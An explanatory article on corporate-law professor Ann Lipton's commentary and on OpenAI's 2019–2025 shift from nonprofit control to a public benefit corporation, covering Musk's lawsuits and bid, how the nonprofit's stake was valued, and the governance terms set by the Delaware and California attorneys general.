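# Ann Lipton on OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation and its review by state attorneys general

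## Lipton, OpenAI's original structure and the question of who may sue (to August 2024)

Ann M. Lipton is an American professor of corporate law who has commented in the press on the legal structure of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 the charity set up a for-profit arm to run the business and take investors' money. In October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California had reviewed the plan, OpenAI turned that arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects alongside shareholders' returns. The conversion raised questions about the price of the charity's stake, the power of the two attorneys general and the control the charity would keep. A 2024 lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early donor, had already raised the question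 of who has the right to sue OpenAI if it strays from its charitable aims.

Lipton taught at Tulane University from 2015 until she moved to Colorado in 2025, according to her CV on the University of Colorado Law School's site. She clerked for Justice David Souter at the US Supreme Court and then practiced in New York for more than ten years, mostly representing investors who sued companies, according to her faculty page, University of Colorado Law School's *Ann Lipton*. Her research covers corporate governance and securities law. She writes for the Business Law Prof Blog and hosts a podcast, *Shareholder Primacy*, with the activist investor Mike Levin, in which they discuss shareholder fights and securities cases. Musk is a regular subject of hers. She co-wrote an article on Twitter's 2022 suit to make him complete his purchase of the company, and she discussed that case and PBCs in a podcast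 episode on the site of the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI). Politico quoted her in its November 2023 article "OpenAI and the future of the corporation". OpenAI had a charity at the top of its structure, but none of the articles on Lipton's CV is about charities.

### A charity in charge of a business

The OpenAI nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., is a Delaware corporation without shareholders. Like any charity, it can earn money and pay salaries but cannot distribute profits, and federal tax law denies charitable status to an organization whose earnings go to insiders. The law requires it to use its assets for the charitable purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. The 2015 certificate gave that purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit, and added that the corporation would seek to open-source its technology "when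 applicable". In the later wording, the purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general, stresses that building AGI is not itself the mission.

Building it was still expensive, and in 2019 the nonprofit created a subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors. The lawyer Heather Meeker explained in *OpenAI–What Happened?* (2023) that the subsidiary capped profits at 100 times any investment. An investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything the business earned beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied cloud computing. Meeker noted that "capped profit" is not a category in corporate law. OpenAI's lawyers could invent it because the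 business was first in a limited partnership and later in a limited liability company (LLC), whose members set most of the rules by contract in both cases.

That freedom extends to fiduciary duty, the legal duty of managers and directors to act with care and loyalty for those they serve or for a stated purpose. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, but the parties to a Delaware LLC can expand, narrow or eliminate it. Businesses mostly use this latitude to protect managers from investors, whereas OpenAI used it to protect its mission from them. The LLC's operating agreement ranked the mission above any obligation to make a profit. The essay *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* highlights the agreement's warning to investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

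The nonprofit owned the company that managed the LLC, so the nonprofit's directors governed the business. They also chose their own successors. Investors had a claim on profits but no vote on the board. OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit arm, which is true on paper.

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all of the roughly 700 employees threatened to leave, and by early the next Wednesday OpenAI had a deal to reinstate him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What turmoil over a CEO tells us about the future of AI*. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Legal experts told Reuters that week that few people could force OpenAI to change its governance, and that Microsoft's chief executive was not among them (Godoy, 2023, *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes*). The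 board nonetheless gave way to employees who had no legal power over it. The consumer group Public Citizen took the matter to California's attorney general, arguing that the for-profit side had won a dispute that the nonprofit should have won under the law and OpenAI's own structure.

### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

OpenAI eventually chose to make its business a PBC, which differs from both a charity and an LLC. Delaware's statute requires a PBC to name a specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit.

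Descriptions of the PBC differ on whether it may or must pursue goals other than profit. A host of Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*, an economics podcast, introduced it as a for-profit that is "supposed to be allowed" to consider other things. OpenAI describes its own PBC as required to advance its mission. The statute supports OpenAI's reading, since it says that directors "shall" balance competing interests. But the duty is easy to satisfy. An informed and disinterested director meets it unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. The statute also expressly provides that directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the benefit.

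Under Section 367 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, only stockholders who hold, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over the balancing requirement. If the company trades on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. At the $852 billion valuation that California Insider reported in 2026, 2 percent of OpenAI comes to about $17 billion, so only its very largest holders could sue while it is private. If it were listed, any investor with $2 million of its stock could sue. Neither customers nor the people whose interests the directors are supposed to weigh can sue under the section.

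The default PBC protects the mission less than the old LLC did, because its directors balance the mission against other interests and can decide against it. A Not for Private Gain follow-up letter explains that PBC directors have no primary duty to put the mission above all else unless the company writes one into its certificate, whereas the LLC's operating agreement already contained one.

A PBC differs even more from a charity. It can pay dividends, and its shareholders can sell it. Since 2020, they have also been able to drop the public benefit altogether with an ordinary majority of the shares. A charity has no such option. According to an article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, a charity that wants to change its overall purpose needs a court's authorization to apply the change to assets it has already devoted to the old purpose, and the state attorney general takes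 part as a "necessary party".

### Why the attorney general speaks for the public

The attorney general has that role because a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, usually cannot speak for themselves. If every one of them had standing, the right to bring a particular claim to court, the nonprofit would spend its money defending lawsuits from strangers who would have run it differently. The common law therefore gave the claim to one public official, but when that official does nothing, usually nobody else can bring it.

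Two state attorneys general have authority over OpenAI. As the ProMarket article explains, Delaware's has it because the nonprofit incorporated there, and California's because the nonprofit does business and holds assets there.

Delaware's attorney general can sue a charity's directors for breach of fiduciary duty in the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, and can ask that court to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers. It is less certain how strictly the court would judge the directors. In an analysis of the Altman episode, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) cites a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision, *Oberly v. Kirby*, for the rule that courts measure nonprofit directors' duties by standards developed for business corporations, which are forgiving. But the court also held in that case that people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals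 and protect its assets, and an attorney general would base a case on that duty.

California's attorney general supervises charities under a statute that also covers out-of-state charities with business or property in California. Charities must register and file reports. The attorney general can demand records, investigate and sue, and can also authorize a private party, called a relator, to sue in the public's name.

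In comments that Fortune (2024) carried in October, Jill Horwitz, a UCLA law professor who has studied OpenAI, said that the charitable purpose must always win when the two sides of a joint venture between a nonprofit and a for-profit conflict. She said that ensuring this is the job of the board first, "and then the regulators and the court", and did not mention donors.

### Musk's suit and Lipton's reply

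Musk, who had given the nonprofit $44.6 million over five years and left its board in 2018, sued in San Francisco Superior Court in a complaint dated February 29, 2024. He alleged that he, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made a "Founding Agreement" to run OpenAI as a nonprofit for humanity's benefit, and that OpenAI had broken it by keeping its GPT-4 model closed and licensing it to Microsoft. His claims included breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair business practices. He asked for money and an order holding OpenAI to its founding mission.

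Lipton responded at once. Zahn (2024), in *Elon Musk sues OpenAI. Some legal experts cast doubt on the case*, an ABC News article of March 1, quotes a post on X in which she called the suit "sour grapes". She said it amounted to "an argument that Altman hasn't managed the various entities as Musk would prefer", and that there were "all kinds of reasons" why business law "wouldn't permit this kind of suit".

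She did not give those reasons in the article, so any account of them is a reconstruction. The business judgment rule fits her words best. Under it, courts do not second-guess directors who decide in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake, and *Oberly* gives charity directors much the same protection. The rule seems to cover decisions such as whether to publish a model's code and how closely to work with Microsoft.

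This argument depends heavily on Lipton's description of the suit, however. Dana Brakman Reiser (2024), a nonprofit law specialist at Brooklyn Law School, instead described the fiduciary claim as Musk's allegation that the directors had let assets donated for charitable purposes be used for private, for-profit ones. The business judgment rule is a much weaker defense to that claim, because directors have very little discretion over whether to pursue a charity's purpose, even though they have wide discretion over how to pursue it.

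Standing is the more serious obstacle because it blocks the fiduciary claim under either description. In a business corporation, a shareholder who thinks the directors have harmed the company can bring a derivative suit on its behalf, but the nonprofit has no shareholders. Brakman Reiser told Fortune in March 2024 that in general only other directors or an attorney general could bring such a suit, and Musk had been off the board for six years. His donations did not help him much. Brian Quinn, a corporate law professor at Boston College, told Fortune in October 2024 that donors had very little legal basis for demanding their money back or redirecting its use after it had changed hands, and said, "All those cases fail." California's unfair competition law also requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and Musk had made his gifts years before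 GPT-4 existed.

That left the contract claim, so Musk built his case around a Founding Agreement. A party to a contract can sue on it without anyone's permission, even if the other party is a charity. But he had no signed agreement. Dave Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania told ABC that people rarely begin a relationship of this sort with oral promises that they could later sue on, and thought the claim weak from the start. Musk pointed instead to the certificate of incorporation and to later messages, such as one from 2017 in which Altman professed enthusiasm for the nonprofit structure. Neither helps him much, because the certificate promised open-sourcing only "when applicable" and a nonprofit was still at the top of OpenAI's structure in 2024. Samuel Brunson, a nonprofit law scholar at Loyola University Chicago, pointed out in comments collected by the newsletter LittleLaw that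 Musk said OpenAI could not license AGI to Microsoft, yet conceded in his complaint that OpenAI's board decides what counts as AGI. OpenAI's lawyers asked the court in April to throw the case out and called the agreement "make-believe", according to Law360's *'Make Believe' Can't Form Basis Of Lawsuit, OpenAI Says* (2024).

### The case for letting a donor sue

Charity law, at least in California, leaves more room for private plaintiffs than Lipton's remark about business law would suggest. The state's statute on charitable trusts lets several people besides the attorney general sue when a charity's managers breach such a trust, including officers, directors and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets. California's courts have also been fairly willing to let private plaintiffs sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state's supreme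 court let a minority of a charity's trustees sue the majority, reasoning that the attorney general's power was not exclusive. In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), an appeals court let a donor that had given $1 million for a professorship sue to enforce the conditions of the gift, which it treated as a contract.

A founder who gave more than forty times as much on agreed terms could have made a respectable argument from those cases, but Musk had difficulty proving the terms. The donor in the UCLA case had put its conditions in writing, whereas Musk was asking a court to piece his together from a corporate filing and old e-mails. On that evidence Lipton's skepticism looks well founded, although "wouldn't permit" is a little too strong as a description of the law as a whole.

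There is also a policy argument for letting donors sue, whether or not Musk is a good plaintiff. Benjamin Leff, a tax and nonprofit law professor at American University, expected Musk's claims to fail. But he wrote in ProMarket that the suit raised a fundamental question about whether entrepreneurs can use nonprofit law to make a believable promise that their venture will serve the public. Federal charity law does not help donors, since only the Internal Revenue Service can enforce it. State attorneys general can act, but Brakman Reiser thinks their offices are short of resources for the job. If donors cannot sue and officials lack the resources to, a charitable purpose depends largely on the directors' willingness to honor it, and the events of November 2023 had just shown the kind of pressure directors can face. Brakman Reiser seemed torn. She told Fortune that the capture of nonprofits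 for profit was "a real concern", but she was less sure that Musk was the person to raise it.

Lipton's remarks are compatible with that worry. She was discussing one kind of suit by one kind of plaintiff, and an attorney general with the same complaint would have had standing and would not have needed a contract. Lipton also did not tell ABC that OpenAI had kept to its charitable purpose.

No judge ruled on whether Lipton was right about the March suit. Musk dropped it in June 2024, shortly before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss, and that August he filed a new *Complaint* (2024) in federal court that led with fraud. He lost that case in 2026, after a trial, because he had sued too late. OpenAI and Microsoft had also called his claims "sour grapes" at the trial, California Insider reported.

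## The plan to end nonprofit control and the price of the nonprofit's stake (September 2024 to April 2025)

Lipton has no known statements from September 2024 to early May 2025 about OpenAI's plan, the price of the nonprofit's stake or Musk's bid for its assets. Other specialists in corporate and charity law, several of them at UCLA, debated these issues publicly.

### The December 2024 plan

OpenAI's wish to restructure became public in the fall of 2024, around the time it raised $6.6 billion. On December 27, it published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its named public benefit (OpenAI, 2024). The PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the LLC for PBC shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire a staff for "charitable initiatives in sectors such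 as health care, education, and science". The nonprofit's power over the business would be reduced to the votes its shares carried.

OpenAI said it was restructuring to raise more money. As a charity, it had raised $137 million in cash, and in 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By late 2024 it expected to need more than that, and wrote that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In a court filing the following April, OpenAI (2025) added that training GPT-4 had taken 67 times as much computing power as training GPT-3, and that all its significant competitors could offer investors and staff ordinary shares.

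Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, doubted that the profit caps deterred investors. In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, he called a hundredfold return exceptional and said the idea that such a cap prevented investment "seems rich to me". Investors nevertheless wanted the change enough to write it into their terms. The October 2024 round valued OpenAI at $157 billion and included a promise to finish the conversion by late 2026, according to Fortune (2025). Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that if OpenAI missed the deadline, it would have to repay the $6.6 billion it had raised with 9 percent interest. The next round, in April 2025, raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. OpenAI could have to return $20 billion of it if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025, according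 to ProMarket.

These terms are good evidence that investors valued the change, but weaker evidence that the mission required it, because OpenAI had agreed to the deadlines it was now under pressure to meet.

### What the nonprofit had to sell

A fair price had to cover the nonprofit's share of ordinary profits, its claim to everything above the investors' caps, and its control of the company. OpenAI had not published the figures needed to calculate even the first. The best evidence was a tax filing in which the nonprofit reported no "controlled entities", a term from the tax code. Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's center on philanthropy and nonprofits, told Transformer that this probably meant the nonprofit had a right to no more than half of future profits. If the company was worth $157 billion, half would be $78.5 billion.

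The nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps is harder to price because it pays out only if OpenAI succeeds enormously. The first investors, who put in a little over $100 million in 2019, could take out about $10 billion before they reached their cap. Engadget also cited a report that OpenAI had changed the caps in 2023 so that they would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years, which further delays any payment to the nonprofit. The claim could be worth almost nothing if OpenAI became merely a very successful software company, but more than everything else put together if it built AGI. That range helps explain why valuation experts could not tell Transformer whether the nonprofit was owed nearer $1 billion or $100 billion.

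The nonprofit also controlled OpenAI, however small its share of the profits. Michael Labriola, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, told Transformer that removing this control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors. Lawyers disagreed about whether the nonprofit had to be paid for giving it up. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of the investment firm Hangar Management, saw no legal obligation to compensate the nonprofit for control separately from its share of the company's value. Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the nonprofit had to be paid for everything of value it lost.

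Chan Loui and Horwitz seem to have the stronger argument. Charity directors have a duty to protect the charity's assets, and a right that investors would pay a great deal to remove is hard to describe as anything but an asset. Yet OpenAI's April filing described the deal as an exchange of the nonprofit's "current economic interest" for shares. The open letter Not for Private Gain pointed out that, under this description, the nonprofit might get nothing for giving up control.

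The nonprofit also could not easily have avoided the question by selling shares gradually until it held a minority. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* explained that buyers who did not know the plan would underpay, because they would expect the nonprofit to stay in charge. The nonprofit would also still have to reconcile giving up control with its mission.

### Why insiders cannot simply agree on a price

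Fair market value is the price that informed and independent parties would agree on. That price is believable because the buyer normally wants to pay less than the seller wants to accept, and they have to bargain. At OpenAI, the same board governed both the charity and the business, and the chief executive of the business sat on it, so nobody negotiating the price had a clear interest in making the PBC's other shareholders pay more.

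According to Transformer, the charity's board would ideally have hired its own valuation lawyers to argue with those of the for-profit arm and the investors. Chan Loui doubted that this board would push hard, because the directors who had tried to slow things down had left after the Altman episode. Independent financial advisers can estimate the worth of the assets they are asked to value, but the board decides whether those assets include control and whether to reject a poor offer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, Chan Loui discussed why the nonprofit needed steady cash as well as shares, which it might be unable to sell for years.

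### Musk's bid

In the fall of 2024, press reports put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $37.5 billion, roughly a quarter of the company. On February 10, 2025, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff sent the board an offer of $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets, on behalf of Musk's AI company xAI and a group of investment funds. They bid for the assets because nobody can buy the charity itself. Horwitz explained in Fortune (2025) that only another nonprofit could own the charity, but that it could sell its assets. Toberoff also wrote to the attorneys general that the charity had to be "fairly compensated" for losing control of such a powerful technology.

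The bid was 2.6 times the stake's reported value of $37.5 billion, but Musk was offering to buy control as well as the nonprofit's financial interest, and it was unclear whether the $37.5 billion included anything for control. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* put the usual control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to run a company, at 20 to 30 percent, with a high of 70 percent. The table adds a 30 percent premium to a 25 percent stake in two ways.

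| Value of the whole company | 25% stake | Stake plus 30% of the stake's value | Stake plus 30% of the company's value | Musk's bid as a share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $157 billion | $39 billion | $51 billion | $86 billion | 62% |
| $300 billion | $75 billion | $98 billion | $165 billion | 32% |

In an ordinary takeover, the buyer pays the premium on the shares it buys, because control comes with the shares. OpenAI's nonprofit had full control regardless of its share of the profits, so there is a fair case for measuring the premium against the whole company's value. If the company is valued at $157 billion, Musk's bid exceeds every figure in the row. At $300 billion, the value OpenAI was already discussing with the investor SoftBank that February, the bid roughly matches the figure for the smaller premium and falls far short of the figure for the larger one.

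These calculations are rough because investors in both rounds expected the restructuring to go through, so their valuations probably already included some of the gain from ending nonprofit control. In that case the nonprofit's premium would have to come out of the other holders' shares. A premium of 30 percent of the company would raise the nonprofit's stake from 25 to 55 percent. If the shares carried ordinary votes, that majority would give the nonprofit control of the company, even though the premium was meant to compensate it for giving up control.

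Musk's bid made a low price for the nonprofit's stake harder to defend. *'OpenAI is not for sale'* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025) quotes Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, as saying that the board was on "perfectly solid footing" in refusing the offer but could not ignore what it implied about the value of the assets. Ghaffary and Metz suggested that Musk might have raised the minimum price.

"Floor" is too strong, though, because the bidders fit the definition of fair market value badly. According to OpenAI's April filing, they supplied no evidence of financing and had not examined the business. One backer, the fund manager Ron Baron, said on television that he had committed $5 million and suggested that the point was to get "discovery", meaning access to OpenAI's information. OpenAI also traced the price to a joke about a character called 974 Praf in an Iain Banks novel. OpenAI made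 these claims while suing Musk over the bid, so it had a strong incentive to belittle the offer. But Musk's own lawyers said that he would withdraw if OpenAI stopped the conversion, so the offer was at least partly a bargaining move. A rival may also pay more than the market would in order to remove a competitor. The bid gave the attorneys general good reason to ask how anyone had arrived at $37.5 billion, but it did not establish the correct figure.

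The board unanimously rejected the offer on February 14. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was "not for sale" and called the offer an attempt to disrupt a competitor. Andrew Nussbaum, a lawyer for the board, said that the directors' only fiduciary duty was to the mission and that a competitor could not decide what was best for the mission. The law probably allowed the directors to refuse. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, the board of a business corporation must in some circumstances sell to the highest bidder, but Dorff told Engadget that he did not think the doctrine would oblige the nonprofit to sell.

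But Nussbaum's argument also made the December plan harder to defend. If directors who served only the mission could turn down $97 billion for control, they had to explain how giving up control to the PBC's shareholders, perhaps for much less, was consistent with the same mission. 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, an episode with Chan Loui about the bid, described the board's problem as comparing how well Musk's offer and the insiders' plan served the charitable mission. Within days, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board, which would help fend off a hostile takeover.

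### Whether any price would be enough

If control is how the charity carries out its purpose, a better valuation does not make up for losing it. Dorff told Engadget he was unsure that "any number" would let the nonprofit do its job without control. He signed the April 2025 open letter, as did the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and a number of former OpenAI employees. The signatories' main question was whether selling control advanced the charitable purpose, and they argued that no sum could buy back the influence over AGI that the nonprofit already had. They said the plan was as if a nonprofit for the safe development of nuclear technology had sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

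The signatories' closest precedent was a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the charitable trust that controlled Hershey Foods from selling its controlling interest. The court found that even a control premium would be inadequate, given how closely the trust and the company depended on each other. That decision does not bind courts in Delaware or California. The signatories also cited *Oberly*, a Delaware case, for the rule that a charity has no power to take an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to its goals.

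In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), Chan Loui and Horwitz approached the problem through the rules for changing a charity's purpose. Under the doctrine of *cy pres*, a court, with the attorney general taking part, first asks whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The court considers a new purpose only if it has, and the new purpose must be as close as possible to the old one.

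They thought OpenAI would fail at both steps. Ensuring that AGI benefits humanity is neither unlawful nor impossible. A purpose is wasteful only when a charity has more money than the purpose needs, and OpenAI said it had too little. That left "impracticable", a vague term that courts rarely apply. Investors' dislike of nonprofit constraints was unlikely to make the purpose impracticable, because the purpose was to protect humanity, not to win a race. OpenAI would fail at the second step, they thought, because health care, education and science are worthy causes but have little connection to AGI.

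Unlike the open letter, Chan Loui and Horwitz would have let the nonprofit stop being the parent company under certain conditions. It would have to receive fair market value, including payment for lost control and a share in OpenAI's future growth, and enough cash to operate. More than half of its directors would need to have no financial interest in OpenAI or its partners. Its new work would have to include monitoring and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI.

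According to Chan Loui in ProMarket, OpenAI answered that it was changing the nonprofit's activities but keeping its purpose, in which case *cy pres* would not apply. The nonprofit would benefit humanity by spending its share of the profits. OpenAI promised "one of the best resourced non-profits in history" and told the court that the PBC would have the same mission. It argued that stopping the restructuring would benefit competitors that did not share that mission.

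The certificate's wording supports this reply more than its critics allow. The nonprofit's purpose includes "conducting and/or funding" AI research, and a foundation can fund research without running a company. It may also support work on AI's effects on society and on safety policy. A rich foundation devoted to those things would have a decent claim to be pursuing the old purpose by new means. But OpenAI's proposal was much more general, and it left out the work that only a controlling owner could do.

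OpenAI had also not shown that it needed to end nonprofit control. It said investors objected to unfamiliar profit interests and a complicated capital structure, but the open letter's signatories saw no obvious reason why fixing those problems required removing the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's one direct argument was that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider" investors' interests. The signatories replied that the board could already consider those interests whenever doing so served the charitable purpose, and that the change would only add the freedom to favor investors when doing so did not serve that purpose.

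## The attorneys general's terms and the control the nonprofit kept (May to October 2025)

No comment by Lipton on the May 2025 reversal or the October outcome has been found, but she had already written about corporate control. *The Three Faces of Control* (Lipton, 2021), published in The Business Lawyer in 2022, examined how Delaware courts decide who counts as a controlling shareholder. Anyone with more than half the votes plainly does. She argued that the law is inconsistent when a shareholder has fewer votes but allegedly runs the company by other means.

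Her solution was to ask why control matters in the case at hand. A controlling shareholder, unlike an ordinary one, owes fiduciary duties to the corporation. Its dealings with the company must go through special approval procedures before a court will defer to them. Investors who challenge a sale of control can sometimes sue in their own names instead of on the company's behalf. Lipton concluded that courts could properly treat the same holder as a controller for some of these purposes but not for others.

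Delaware has since moved toward a more formal test of control. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2025) describes two schools of thought that had coexisted there for two decades, and in March 2025 the legislature wrote a definition into the corporation statute. Under the statute's conflict-of-interest rules, a holder who can choose a majority of the board is a controlling stockholder, however few shares it owns. The OpenAI nonprofit ended up with 26 percent of the PBC and the power to appoint every director, so it meets that definition. Lipton's article is not about OpenAI or charities, but her idea that a holder can have control for one purpose and lack it for another fits the October terms better than either OpenAI's claim that nothing changed or its critics' claim that control was an illusion.

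### The May reversal

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The LLC would still become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would be a large shareholder. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. OpenAI would also remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies", and that everyone would now hold ordinary stock. A company spokesman told Axios that the nonprofit would have a majority of the votes regardless of how many shares it owned (*OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure*, 2025).

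Within days, some of the people behind the April open letter, joined by Dorff, wrote to the attorneys general again. In this follow-up, Not for Private Gain argued that a vote for directors was much weaker than the power the nonprofit already had. As the LLC's manager, the nonprofit could make decisions itself, whereas a shareholder can only choose the decision-makers and perhaps remove them later. The letter quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's remark that shareholders' control is "often latent and indirect in form".

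Replacing directors might not help either. Directors elected by the nonprofit would have the same duty to balance profit against the mission as directors elected by investors. If they concluded that they had to put profit first, the nonprofit could fire them, but their successors would have the same duty and face the same facts.

80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, an interview with a lawyer who had signed both letters, went further. According to its introduction, PBC directors cannot by default put the public interest above profit even if they and the controlling shareholder want to. That is too strong, because the balancing duty is loose enough to let a director favor the mission in almost any real case. A nonprofit that wanted a mission-minded board could probably have had one.

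The critics had a stronger argument when they said that nobody could compel such a board to act. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who organized the letters, told Lawfare that a PBC owes only "some vague balancing". The attorneys general would also lose oversight of each decision that moved from the nonprofit's directors to the PBC's.

### OpenAI's defense

On May 15, OpenAI's lawyers sent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a letter titled *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It answered a group of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders who had asked Bonta in April to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI promised more in the letter than it had in its May 5 announcement. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for any change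 in the mission, any sale and any other change of control.

The lawyers argued that if control was not changing hands, Musk's bid and the petitioners' request for a valuation that assumed a change of control were both irrelevant. They also denied that anyone had diverted charitable assets, which they said were mainly the nonprofit's financial interests in the for-profit arm.

But the letter conceded the critics' main legal point, that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against other interests. It presented this as "accountability to investors" and did not offer to put the mission first. It also compared OpenAI with Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company behind the Firefox browser. That comparison does little to support OpenAI's case, because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, so the company's directors have no outside shareholders' interests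 to balance against the mission.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company, and she and Bonta prompted the May reversal. On October 27, 2025, Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) listing his conditions. The next day, Jennings issued a statement of no objection, meaning that her office would not oppose the recapitalization. Their terms largely match.

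The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N stock. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the holder of this stock alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. The nonprofit must also approve in writing any change to the PBC's stated mission, any sale of the company or its material assets, and, with some exceptions, any new stock that can vote for directors. These rights fix one weakness of an ordinary PBC, whose shareholders can drop the public benefit by majority vote.

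Shareholders can also remove directors, though only by a two-thirds vote and only up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which cites the PBC's charter. Critics worried that investors would use this power against directors they thought cared too much about the mission. For now this would be hard to do. If the nonprofit votes its 26 percent against a removal, the holders of about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to vote for it, which is impossible without Microsoft. If a removal did succeed, the nonprofit would name the replacement. Removals will become easier if new share issues dilute the nonprofit's stake.

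The most important change from the May plan is that the PBC's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". On these issues the mission therefore has the priority that the LLC agreement gave it across the whole business. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* points out that on everything else the directors still balance the mission against other interests. Not for Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule did not explicitly cover other decisions in which money and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

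The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee is responsible for applying the rule to new models. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases them, and can demand changes or halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a PBC director, but he can attend the PBC's board meetings and receives the information its directors get.

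When the recapitalization closed, the nonprofit had eight directors, and all but Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI says this overlap avoids "fragmented governance". The MOU requires one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, which would leave six of the eight on both boards if the nonprofit's board stayed the same size. It also requires annual training for the shared directors on their separate duties, and a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, which itself decides who is independent.

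Shared directors make the nonprofit's power to remove PBC directors much less useful, since its directors would mostly be voting on whether to fire themselves. Not for Private Gain noted that if these directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, the Class N shares would do little except protect them from large investors such as Microsoft. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit arm. The board's firing of Altman in 2023 counts against this claim, although the firing's failure supports it. Weissman's objection is about the people on the board, but the nonprofit's legal powers are real, and a future board with fewer shared members could use them.

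The terms also let the attorneys general monitor the company. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff four times a year. The PBC must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission. The nonprofit must give Bonta at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut to the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Jennings also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

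The MOU expressly leaves the nonprofit's board free to give up its Class N shares, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court to stop it. But three weeks' notice and a full set of facts make such a suit far more practical than one filed afterward. The headquarters clause also matters because Bonta's authority depends on OpenAI's presence in California.

### A profitable model that the committee thinks unsafe

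Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that would earn billions of dollars. The model falls within the company's risk thresholds, but the Safety and Security Committee thinks it could help amateurs make a biological weapon. The table shows who would decide whether to release it and how that has changed.

| Structure | Who can stop the release | Under which duty | Who can sue if they wrongly allow it |
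|---|---|---|---|
| LLC, 2019 to 2025 | The nonprofit's board, as manager | Mission before profit | The attorneys general or a nonprofit director |
| December 2024 plan | The PBC's board | Balance the mission, shareholders and people affected | Holders of at least 2 percent of the shares |
| October 2025 terms | The Safety and Security Committee | Mission only | The attorneys general or a nonprofit director |

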